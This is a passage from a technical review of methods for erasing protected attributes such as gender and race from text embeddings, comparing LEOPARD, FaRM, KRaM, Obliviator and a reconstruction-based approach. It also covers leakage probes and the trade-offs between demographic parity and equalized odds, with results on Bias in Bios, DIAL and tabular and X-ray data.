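Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, uses an orthogonal projection, which keeps r directions of the embedding and deletes the rest. A larger r preserves more information. Training chooses the directions that minimize the unbiased estimate of MMD² between the groups, summed over five Gaussian kernels with bandwidths from one-eighth to twice the typical distance between embeddings. The projection can't rescale the directions it keeps, so it can't lower the penalty by shrinking the embeddings. LEOPARD worked better when LEACE first removed the strong linear signal.

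Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's method, FaRM, measures how spread out the embeddings are, using the number of bits per vector needed to store them to within an error ε:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(nε²) · ZᵀZ)

Here Z is a matrix with one row for each of the n texts, and d is the length of each embedding. Unsupervised FaRM maximizes R over the whole collection to preserve information, and within each group so that texts from the same group don't resemble one another.

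R depends only on ZᵀZ, so it doesn't reflect differences that leave this matrix unchanged. If eight embeddings are evenly spaced around a circle and alternate between the groups, each group is spread equally in all directions. Both parts of FaRM's objective are then as high as they can be for vectors of that length, but a flexible probe can still identify every embedding's group. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduces a variant, KRaM, which weights pairs of texts by how similar their attribute values are and constrains the overall spread.

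Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the three methods on frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies, using small neural-network probes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Gender probe | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, r = 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, r = 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Always guessing the larger gender gives 53.5% accuracy. LEOPARD with 150 directions hides gender slightly better than KRaM and keeps 14 points more profession accuracy. On DIAL, LEOPARD does worse than FaRM and KRaM. It leaves race accuracy at 57.2%, compared with 53.7% for the other two, and loses more sentiment accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which can need to delete many directions to hide a nonlinearly encoded attribute.

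Akbari and colleagues found more leakage by using stronger probes. When they ran their ten probes on frozen BERT embeddings, accuracy with the best earlier method was still above the majority rate by 12 points for race in the mention task, 9 for race in the sentiment task and 8 for gender in the biographies. The gaps were 12 to 14 points with the fine-tuned embeddings discussed earlier. They tested INLP, kSAL, FaRM and KRaM, but not LEOPARD.

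### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, works in rounds of two steps. The first trains a small encoder to minimize

HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁ · HSIC(Z, E) − τ₂ · HSIC(Z, E′) − τ₃ · HSIC(Z, Y)

where E′ is the encoder's input in the current round. The first term hides the attribute and the others preserve information. Unsupervised erasure drops the last term. In supervised erasure that term dominates, with a weight of 4 compared with at most 0.05 for E and E′.

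Akbari and colleagues keep the terms for E and E′ even when task labels are available. HSIC sums the strengths of all the separate patterns linking two variables, so training can raise HSIC(Z, Y) by strengthening one pattern while losing a weaker one. A pattern weakly related to Y may be more strongly related to E.

The second step finds the functions of Z in the kernel's space that covary most with E, E′ and Y while having zero covariance with S. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no gradient descent. The values of these functions become the encoder's input in the next round. On its own, this step would be linear erasure inside one kernel's feature space, with the weakness described above. It is meant to make useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve while the HSIC penalty removes more of S.

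Akbari and colleagues also trained a single encoder without the rounds. Accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy reached the majority rate. A four-layer encoder trained this way produced the embeddings described earlier, in which a support vector machine found gender information that neural-network probes missed. Minimizing HSIC with a flexible encoder was therefore not enough to remove the gender information.

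When run in rounds, Obliviator brought all ten probes close to the majority rate on every dataset. The last few points of accuracy take the longest to remove. On frozen BERT embeddings of the biographies, unsupervised erasure took about eight minutes, two-thirds of which was needed to lower gender accuracy from 60% to the majority rate. On fine-tuned embeddings it took 73 minutes, nearly all of it after gender accuracy had fallen below 63%.

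Task labels helped most on DIAL, where supervised erasure removed race with little loss of accuracy on mentions or sentiment. They helped less on the frozen embeddings of biographies. Akbari and colleagues suggest that classifying 28 professions already draws on much of the information in the embedding, so the terms for E and E′ preserve that information fairly well without labels.

### Other language models

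Akbari and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with frozen embeddings from GPT-2, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and DeepSeek (7 billion). On GPT-2, Obliviator's trade-off was about the same as on BERT, but FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy to nearly chance. Trade-offs were better on Llama and DeepSeek. With supervised erasure on DeepSeek, they report only a mild loss of profession accuracy when gender accuracy fell to the majority rate. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

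A rough calculation partly supports this. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because occupation alone predicts gender with about 62% accuracy. If the two groups are equal in size, the total variation distance between men's and women's occupations is about 0.24. Suppose a classifier's predictions differ between the genders by the same amount. Giving both genders the same distribution of predictions would then require changing half of that, or 12% of the predictions. A classifier with 80% accuracy, which is typical for BERT, would still be right at least 68% of the time. If erasure pushes accuracy well below that, the correlation between gender and occupation can't fully explain the loss.

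### Skewed samples

The sample used to train the eraser also matters. Akbari and colleagues applied unsupervised Obliviator to DeepMoji embeddings of tweets and varied the share of African-American English among the happy tweets, with the complementary share among the sad ones. The table shows sentiment accuracy, in percent, before erasure and once accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 55%.

| African-American English among happy tweets | Before | After |
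|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 57.8 |

Erasure lowers accuracy by less than a point on the even sample and by almost 15 points on the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to bias in the estimate of HSIC on skewed samples. But FaRM, which doesn't use HSIC, also loses accuracy on skewed data. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's experiments, its sentiment accuracy was 74.8% on the even split and 63.5% on the 80% split, while accuracy at predicting race was close to 50% on both.

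The simpler explanation is that sentiment alone predicts race with 80% accuracy in the most skewed sample, so any method that hides race in that sample must also remove much of the sentiment. The method cannot detect that the correlation comes from the sampling. Balancing the groups within each task label before training would avoid this problem, but it requires task labels, which unsupervised erasure is meant to work without.

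### Reconstructing the embedding from Z and the group

Simai and colleagues preserve information by reconstruction instead of HSIC. An encoder turns E into Z, and a decoder d tries to recover E from Z together with the group label. The loss is

average of ‖E − d(Z, S)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, S)

Moyer and colleagues also gave their decoder the group label, but used a mutual-information penalty.

Suppose an embedding E is a single number that combines a person's job and gender. The job contributes 0, 10 or 20, and gender adds or subtracts 1. The encoder can remove gender by rounding E to the nearest ten, so its output Z contains only the job. The decoder also receives the gender label, so it can add or subtract the 1 again and reconstruct E perfectly. If Z left out the job as well, the decoder could not recover E, and the reconstruction loss would rise.

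The general argument uses the identity from which Moyer and colleagues derived their bound. With E in place of the text, it is

I(Z;S) = I(Z;E) − H(E|S) + H(E|Z,S)

If Z is independent of S, the left-hand side is zero, so

I(Z;E) = H(E|S) − H(E|Z,S)

Because H(E|S) depends only on the data, among embeddings independent of S, the one that preserves the most information about E is the one from which a decoder that knows S can best reconstruct E. The embedding that maximizes HSIC(Z, E), which Obliviator uses, need not preserve the most information. Shrinking Z lowers HSIC without losing information, so maximizing HSIC may favour embeddings that suit the kernel.

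### The theorem and its assumptions

Simai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that:

- the frozen embedding is a function of S and some remaining content U, and no two combinations of S and U give the same embedding;
- U is independent of S;
- the decoder reconstructs E perfectly from Z and S;
- Z is independent of S across the whole population, not just the training sample.

Then I(Z;E) = H(U), so Z preserves all the remaining content, and no embedding independent of S can preserve more. They call this perfect nonlinear guardedness.

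The last assumption already means that no probe can predict the attribute. The theorem adds that nothing else is lost. Training may not reach the independence the theorem assumes.

A trained model can fail to meet the other assumptions too. In their experiments, Z has 512 dimensions, while the frozen embeddings have between 768 and 4,096, and reconstruction is never perfect. For this case, they also prove that a small reconstruction error means a small loss of content, provided that small changes in the embedding can't correspond to large changes in content.

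The least realistic assumption is that U and S are independent, because occupation depends on gender in the biographies. When U and S are dependent, low reconstruction error can be misleading. For example, if the content is a person's height, the encoder could replace it with the person's height percentile among people of the same gender. The percentile is independent of gender, and the decoder can recover the height from the percentile and the gender. But the percentile alone isn't enough for a task that needs the height.

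Simai and colleagues used artificial data to test the effect of dependence between the attribute and the content. The content was three numbers, and the attribute had four values. As they made the attribute depend more strongly on the first number, a probe's accuracy in predicting the attribute stayed at chance, and the other two numbers remained almost fully recoverable from Z. The first number gradually became harder to recover, but most of it could still be recovered at moderate levels of dependence.

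### Results on the biographies and tweets

The next table compares profession accuracy on the biographies at similar levels of gender accuracy, all in percent. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% gender accuracy. For models other than BERT, the range covers the two versions of Obliviator.

| Frozen embedding | Gender probe | Reconstruction | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56 unsupervised, 61 supervised |
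| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| Llama | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

The reconstruction method keeps 13 points more profession accuracy on BERT than supervised Obliviator, although it uses no profession labels. It also stays above the 68% from the rough calculation, while both versions of Obliviator fall below it. Much of Obliviator's loss on BERT therefore seems to come from the method itself. The Llama result is impressive for profession accuracy, but gender can still be predicted with accuracy about 9 points above the majority rate.

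These figures come from the method's inventors, who reported the best of five training runs for each method. Akbari and colleagues describe the loss as mild, which is hard to reconcile with their DeepSeek result of 70%, about 15 points below the accuracy on unmodified embeddings. Still, only a large error would reverse the ranking on BERT.

The reconstruction method did about as well as supervised Obliviator on DIAL's mention task, and kept more accuracy on the sentiment task when leakage was low. It clearly beat unsupervised Obliviator on both tasks.

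Training is also simpler because it uses one loss and isn't split into rounds. Simai and colleagues use the partial remedies for shrinking embeddings described earlier, normalizing Z to length 1 and resetting the bandwidth to the median distance in each batch, with a floor of 0.05. On BERT, training for 500 epochs instead of 200 lowered gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7%, but also lowered profession accuracy by 4 points. They estimate that 500 epochs take about 9 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for 15 rounds of Obliviator, although Akbari and colleagues reported finishing the same erasure in 8 minutes.

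The decoder can also change an embedding's apparent gender when given the other label. When Simai and colleagues did this with BERT embeddings of women's biographies, an existing gender classifier labelled 99.9% of the results male. This is useful for someone who can't retrain a classifier, but the original gender may still be recoverable. In a similar test on Llama 2, new probes recovered it with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 78.1% before the change.

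### Other probes and a direct test of independence

The main results use neural-network probes with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues also trained three other kinds of probe on the erased BERT embeddings. The table gives their accuracy on the protected attribute, in percent.

| Probe | Biographies, gender | Mention, race | Sentiment, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger group | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
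| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

The nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts the group from the most similar embeddings, did best on two of the three datasets. Its 57.3% on the mention set implies a total variation distance of at least 0.14 between the groups, whereas the network's score implies only about 0.06. Testing only with the network would have underestimated the leakage.

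On the sentiment set, every probe's accuracy is within about a percentage point of the 63.1% majority rate, but this can hide a large difference between the groups' embeddings because the groups are unequal in size. Even if the embeddings fully revealed the group of 41% of the Standard American English tweets, no probe could exceed 63.1% accuracy if the remaining embeddings were indistinguishable by group.

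A permutation test doesn't have this problem. It checks whether HSIC between Z and S, measured on texts not used in training, is higher than at least 95% of the values from 500 random shuffles of the group labels, so its false-alarm rate is about 5%. Simai and colleagues ran the test on 20 separate samples at each of three sizes. The table shows how many times it detected a dependence at each size.

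| Embedding | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT, either task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After erasure, mention | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| After erasure, sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The erased embeddings are much closer to being independent of race than the originals, with HSIC lower by a factor of at least 67, but they aren't fully independent. With 5,000 tweets, the test detects a dependence in half of the sentiment samples, where the probes had found almost nothing. DIAL has 160,000 training tweets for each task, so someone trying to recover race from these embeddings could have far more data than the test used.

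## When removing the attribute makes decisions fairer and when it does not

People usually remove race or gender from an embedding because they want fairer decisions. Whether that works depends on what they mean by fair, and on whether the label the system predicts is more common in some groups than in others.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, and write Ŷ = 1 for yes. Demographic parity requires the same rate of yes decisions in both groups:

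P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Equalized odds requires the same rate among people who share a true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

This compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that requires only one of the two rates to be equal across groups.

Suppose 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are qualified according to the labels. A system that shortlists 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, whatever their gender, satisfies equalized odds. But it shortlists 52% of the men and 31% of the women, so it misses demographic parity by 21 percentage points.

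If the embedding Z has the same distribution in both groups (marginal independence), so does any decision based on Z alone, which gives demographic parity. If Z has the same distribution in both groups among texts with the same label (class-conditional independence), decisions based on Z alone satisfy equalized odds. Neither guarantee holds if the system also uses other information, such as a postcode, or sets a different cut-off for each group.

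A classifier can satisfy parity even when the embedding is not independent of the protected attribute. Parity requires only that one classifier's decisions have the same distribution in each group, while independence guarantees this for every classifier that uses the embedding. For example, race may be perfectly predictable from an embedding even though a particular classifier's decisions don't depend on it.

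A useful embedding usually can't have both kinds of independence. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of positive labels in the two groups. If Z is class-conditionally independent of S, the groups' densities differ by

p(z | S = 1) − p(z | S = 0) = (π₁ − π₀) · [p(z | Y = 1) − p(z | Y = 0)]

If an embedding hides gender within each class, its overall distribution is the same for both groups only if the groups have equal shares of positive labels or the embedding carries no information about the label. When the shares differ, an embedding that hides gender overall and still helps with the task must therefore reveal gender within at least one class.

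### What parity costs when the groups' labels differ

Suppose a system satisfies parity and says yes to a share r of each group. A group's error rate is at least the difference between r and its share of positive labels, because every surplus or missing yes is an error. With e₀ and e₁ for the two error rates,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 30 points. Shortlisting 45% of each group makes each error rate at least 15 points. Shortlisting 60% of each puts all 30 points of this minimum on the women, because half the shortlisted women are then unqualified according to the labels. If the system misses parity by d, the minimum sum falls to |π₀ − π₁| − d.

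The bound is severe for some professions in Bias in Bios. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses only the dataset's surgeons and nurses. In its training data, nurses make up 89.5% of the women and 13.0% of the men, so if a system labels equal shares of women and men as nurses, its error rates for the two groups sum to at least 76.5 percentage points. Women make up 59% of this data, so the highest possible accuracy under parity is about 69%. A system reaches it by classifying every woman correctly and labelling 89.5% of the men as nurses, which misclassifies more than three-quarters of the men.

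With more than two labels, the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions replaces |π₀ − π₁|. Across all 28 professions, that distance is about 0.24. Averaging the bound over two equal groups gives the earlier estimate that parity changes at least 12% of predictions.

### Tests on tables and chest X-rays

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested both kinds of independence on five tables of personal records and two chest X-ray tasks, but not on text. To widen the difference in label rates, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower rate. Their main method uses normalizing flows, which are invertible networks whose output densities can be calculated. They measured leakage by the AUROC of the best of several probes. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one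 group above a random member of the other, and it is 0.5 at chance.

The table shows the fairness gaps, from 0 to 1, after ordinary training and with each kind of independence.

| Data | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, marginal | Parity gap, class-conditional | Odds gap, ordinary | Odds gap, marginal | Odds gap, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
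| Dutch census | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal independence nearly eliminated the parity gap on all five tables, as expected from the proof. However, it made equalized odds worse on four of them, and the main task's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.19. On the Dutch census data, the best probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52 overall, but within classes it rose slightly to 0.79. The summed error rates did not fall below the bound in any of the 2,040 evaluations.

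The Adult result depends on the cut-off. Parikh and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, marginal independence lowers the odds gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model then predicts few high incomes for anyone. The Dutch census result is more robust, since the gap rises with either cut-off.

The evidence for class-conditional independence is weaker than it looks in the table. On Adult, the paper's run-by-run results show odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, not the 0.08 in the table, and the gaps are also larger on three other tables. A probe could still identify sex within classes in the Adult runs, with an AUROC of about 0.8, so those runs may have used settings in which the removal failed. Parikh and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

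On the X-rays, even marginal independence reduced the odds gap, and a moderate penalty did better than a strong one. For edema, the odds gap was 0.102 with ordinary training, 0.019 with the penalty at half strength and 0.048 with it near full strength. Cardiomegaly showed the same pattern. This is probably because ordinary training gives the model more information about sex than the diagnosis needs, and a moderate penalty removes mostly the excess. Parikh and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier studies found fairness benefits because their methods had failed to remove the attribute completely.

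Full removal was hard. Adversarial training on the X-rays, tried at eight strengths, left sex easy to predict. For edema, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, against 0.98 with ordinary training, yet the odds gap was only 0.033. In a smaller comparison with one run per setting, MMD reduced the probe's AUROC to between 0.51 and 0.65 and the diagnostic AUROC from 0.84 to between 0.80 and 0.82. With the flows, the paper's main method, the probe's AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.85. MMD therefore hid sex better than the flows, but only one of the five MMD settings passed the researchers' strict test. The fairness results in the table come from the flows.

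Both kinds of independence also conflict with calibration, which requires, for example, that of the people in each group with a predicted probability of 30%, 30% have the positive label. With marginal independence on Adult, the average predicted probability was 12 percentage points too high for women and 11 percentage points too low for men.

Class-conditional independence has an advantage over marginal independence when label rates change after training. If one group's share of positive labels rises but the texts with each label look the same as before, the embeddings within each class don't change. Marginal independence can fail, because each group is now a different mixture of the classes. Parikh and colleagues trained on data with equal label rates and tested on data with increasingly unequal ones. The parity gap of the marginally independent model rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the odds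 gap of the class-conditional model stayed between 0.03 and 0.05. This matters for text because researchers often balance DIAL and the biographies before training, but a deployed system may receive unbalanced texts.

### Fairness results on text

DIAL's mention task is close to the best case for marginal independence. Both dialects have the same share of mentions, so race and task label are unrelated and a classifier can reach parity without making errors. Akbari and colleagues measured decisions from frozen BERT embeddings before and after applying Obliviator, their kernel-based erasure method. Erasure removed most of the classifier's unequal treatment of the two dialects. The parity gap fell from 0.219 to 0.006, and the root-mean-square difference between the groups' true positive rates across classes fell from 0.211 to 0.042.

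The benefits were less clear on the skewed samples of tweets described earlier. For the most skewed sample, in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, Akbari and colleagues also measured fairness at several stages of the erasure.

| Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy | Parity gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 72.4% | 0.375 | 0.382 |
| 75% | 70.4% | 0.229 | 0.235 |
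| 65% | 64.1% | 0.020 | 0.092 |
| 55% | 57.8% | 0.067 | 0.092 |

Lowering the accuracy of predicting race from the embeddings from 65% to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy by 6 points without making decisions fairer, so an engineer who cares about decisions could have stopped at 65%. Sentiment accuracy also fell more than parity requires. When happy tweets make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, the bound allows up to 70% accuracy.

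On the biographies, Obliviator reduced the true-positive gap much more than the parity gap. With BERT, the true-positive gap fell by 71%, from 0.157 to 0.046, and the parity gap fell by 28%, from 0.0204 to 0.0147. The parity gaps look small because they are averages over 28 professions, most of them rare. If the average gives each profession equal weight, a gap of 0.0147 means a total variation distance of 0.21 between the professions predicted for men and for women. Predicted profession alone could then be used to guess gender with about 60% accuracy, so the embeddings behind these fairness figures probably don't fully hide gender.

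Akbari and colleagues also plotted biographies after erasure, using the features of a network trained to predict gender. With earlier nonlinear methods, men and women remained distinguishable within each profession. A plot is weak evidence of how much a probe could recover, but the result is unsurprising because marginal independence doesn't require the embeddings of men and women to match within a profession. When gender and profession are correlated, erasure that achieves marginal independence can't also match them in every profession without losing the information about profession.

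Pont and Garth's results on surgeons and nurses show the opposite pattern. Their method trains a small network to make gender hard to predict with a linear probe while keeping profession easy to predict. They report that the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession was 78.8% before erasure, about 59% after LEACE and 86.5% with their method, although logistic regression predicted gender with a balanced accuracy below 55%.

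Those figures imply that the embeddings still reveal gender. If every combination has an accuracy of at least 86.5%, the classifier labels at least 77% of the women and at most 25% of the men as nurses. Guessing that everyone labelled a nurse is a woman and everyone else is a man then gives a balanced accuracy of at least 76%. A linear probe can miss this because a few extreme embeddings can equalize the groups' averages while most men and most women stay on opposite sides of the cut-off. The method fails as marginal erasure, but it treats men and women in the same profession more equally than the original embeddings did.

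### Making the penalties class-conditional

Each of the three penalties has a class-conditional version:

- For MMD, split the batch by task label, compute MMD² between the groups within each class, and add up the results. Deka and Sutherland's better version, which compares people who share a task label, works along these lines.
- For adversarial training, give the adversary the true task label as well as the embedding. The label alone then tells it what profession implies about gender, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding the profession.
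- For mutual information, penalize I(Z;S|Y), the quantity that CLINIC aims to reduce. With CLUB, the auxiliary network also receives the task label, and each shuffled pair takes its group label from another text in the same class.

The class-conditional adversary did not help Parikh and colleagues. On the edema X-rays, the odds gap was 0.074 with it and 0.033 with the ordinary adversary, and the probe's AUROC was 0.95 with both. Since neither adversary hid sex, these results are weak evidence about whether class-conditional independence itself helps.

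A class-conditional penalty needs enough texts from every combination of group and class. The biographies have 56 combinations, so a batch of 64 contains about one text from each on average. A batch has about 19 professors, but a rapper appears only about once in every four or five batches. The unbiased estimate of MMD² needs at least two texts from each gender within a class. Even with only surgeons and nurses, a batch of 64 has three or four male nurses on average. If two different nurses of the same gender have an average kernel similarity of 0.6, the biased estimate of MMD² within nurses is about 0.13 too high.

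Larger batches and drawing a fixed number of texts from each combination both help, but neither creates new data. Communities & Crime has only 1,994 rows, and it was the only dataset where class-conditional independence raised the odds gap. The gap also varied widely between runs, with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

Balancing the training data so that gender and profession are unrelated is a partial substitute, because marginal independence then no longer conflicts with predicting the profession. Hauzenberger and colleagues did this by repeating biographies. But gender differences within each profession can still cancel out across professions. Suppose the embedding is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. In balanced data it has the same distribution for men and women, yet within either profession it reveals gender completely. The task loss discourages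 this embedding because it carries no information about profession, but doesn't rule out smaller differences of the same kind.

Class-conditional independence can also remove real differences within a class. Suppose female surgeons' biographies mention children's surgery more often than male surgeons' do. The embedding must then hide this difference, even if a later user wants to find children's surgeons. Parikh and colleagues make the same point about disease severity. If one group's patients are sicker, the same embedding has to stand for different severities in the two groups. Equalized odds also allows levelling down, where the system closes the gap by becoming less accurate for the better-served group.

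### MinDiff and matching scores

When a system has only one task, an engineer can match the groups' scores instead of their embeddings. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, did this with a method called MinDiff. They considered decisions that harm the person, such as flagging a comment as abusive, and wanted equal false positive rates. Their loss is

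loss = CE + λ · MMD(scores in group 0, scores in group 1), for texts with Y = 0 only

The penalty is class-conditional, but it covers only one class and uses one score per text. This avoids two of the problems with embeddings. A single score has no uninformative dimensions to obscure a difference, and it always lies between 0 and 1, which makes the bandwidth easier to choose. Prost and colleagues got the best results with bandwidths of 0.1 to 0.5, close to the spread of the scores. The system needs group labels for only some of the training data and none when it makes decisions.

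Prost and colleagues compared MMD with an earlier penalty on the correlation between score and group. On the Adult income data, the model without a penalty was 84.5% accurate, with a gap of 12 points between men's and women's false positive rates. MMD reduced the gap to below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never reduced the gap below 2 points, and by the time it got that low, accuracy had dropped to about 65%. Prost and colleagues think this is because correlation doesn't compare the full distributions. A test by Parikh and colleagues on the Dutch census data supports this explanation. Matching only the average scores within each class left the odds gap at 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.055 without a penalty, while matching the whole distributions lowered it to 0.024.

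MinDiff also worked in two large commercial systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, which is still far from equal. Neither penalty hurt the main task. In a recommender, the correlation penalty reduced a gap in ranking accuracy by 60%, and MMD removed 65% of what remained. Prost and colleagues describe adversarial training as unstable and present MinDiff as easier to use, but they did not run an adversarial baseline.

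Matching scores protects only the score. The layers underneath can still reveal the group, so the protection doesn't extend to a new classifier trained on them. But matching scores may reduce task performance less than matching embeddings does. When Parikh and colleagues imposed marginal independence on the Dutch census data, the task AUROC was 0.81 with matched scores and 0.71 with matched embeddings.

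MinDiff can stop working in large networks. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested it on two image datasets with networks of different sizes. A network with enough parameters can fit every training label, scoring all positive examples near 1 and all negative ones near 0. Both groups then have nearly the same scores within each class, so the penalty is close to zero and has little effect. But the network's error rates on new images still differ between the groups.

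In one task, Veldanda and colleagues used networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 6% of the blond people were men. In the smallest network they report for this task, MinDiff reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the largest, it reduced the gap from 42.5 to 41.6 points.

Preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly restored MinDiff's benefit. Veldanda and colleagues tried weight decay, early stopping, and flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the task loss falls below a set level. They compared error rates after choosing a separate cut-off for each group to keep the false negative gap within 10 points. The largest network's error was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with it, and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding. On the other dataset, flooding helped only slightly,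 and early stopping and weight decay worked better.

A language model fine-tuned on a small dataset can also fit its labels perfectly, so the same failure is plausible on text. A class-conditional penalty on embeddings is less likely to fail this way, because texts with identical scores can still have different embeddings. Marginal penalties avoid the failure when the groups' label rates differ, because the groups' scores then still differ after a perfect fit.

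### Embeddings with no task label

A general-purpose embedding has no task label to condition on, so *LLM-Assisted Content Conditional Debiasing for Fair Text Embedding* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) conditions on the content of the text. "He is a teacher" and "she is a teacher" have the same content, and the paper's definition of fairness requires their embeddings to be equally far from the embedding of a neutral version of the sentence.

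They used ChatGPT and Gemini to rewrite sentences from news commentary in male, female and neutral versions, which gave about 43,000 triples with each model. After each of ten rounds, they checked the gendered words against a list, corrected the mistakes the language model made most confidently, and added those corrections to the prompt as examples. Some odd sentences remained, such as one in which a woman refers to "her wife and predecessor, Néstor Kirchner".

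They then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with two loss terms. The first penalizes any difference in how similar the male and female versions are to the neutral version, with similarity measured by a Gaussian kernel. The second keeps the neutral version's embedding close to the original model's, which preserves the model's usefulness and gives the first term a stable reference point.

Equal distance is a much weaker condition than making the attribute independent of the embedding given the content, which is how Deng and colleagues describe it. If the male version of a text sits at +1, the female version at −1 and the neutral one at 0, the distances are equal, yet gender can be read perfectly from the embedding. That is partly deliberate, since they want the embedding of a text about a father to retain that he is a father. Under this condition, a search engine ranks both versions equally for a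 query with the neutral embedding, but it would still rank the male version higher for a query at +0.5.

Like FairFil, the method relies on swapping gendered words, so it does not train the encoder to remove the gender information carried by the other words in a text.

### When the labels themselves are biased

The case against marginal independence assumes that the labels are correct. If they are biased, equalized odds can preserve the bias, and demographic parity may be the better goal.

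Suppose that 60% of men and 60% of women are qualified, but past assessors marked half of the qualified women as unqualified. The labels then give rates of 60% and 30%, as in the earlier example. A classifier that reproduces the labels exactly has no recorded errors and satisfies equalized odds, but it rejects half of the qualified women. A classifier that identifies every qualified person correctly satisfies parity. Judged against the labels, it accepts 43% of the women marked unqualified and none of the men marked unqualified. Its error rate for women is 30%, the amount that parity forces here, but every one of these errors is a qualified woman whose label is wrong.

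We can't distinguish this situation from one in which the rates really differ by looking at the data alone, so the argument needs outside evidence about how people assigned the labels. In Bias in Bios, the label is the profession a biography states, and most of the nurses really are women. If the system is meant to sort existing biographies, a prediction that disagrees with the label is usually a real error. If it recommends careers, someone's current profession is a poor measure of what would suit them, and past barriers to women becoming surgeons would count as bias in the labels. In DIAL, the sentiment labels come from emojis, which could represent one group's feelings less accurately than the other's.

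Even when the true rates are equal, parity doesn't ensure that the right people benefit. A system could shortlist the best 40% of men and a random 40% of women. An embedding that is marginally independent of gender allows this if the encoder captures qualifications well in men's applications and poorly in women's. Detecting the problem requires accurate labels for at least a sample of people from each group.
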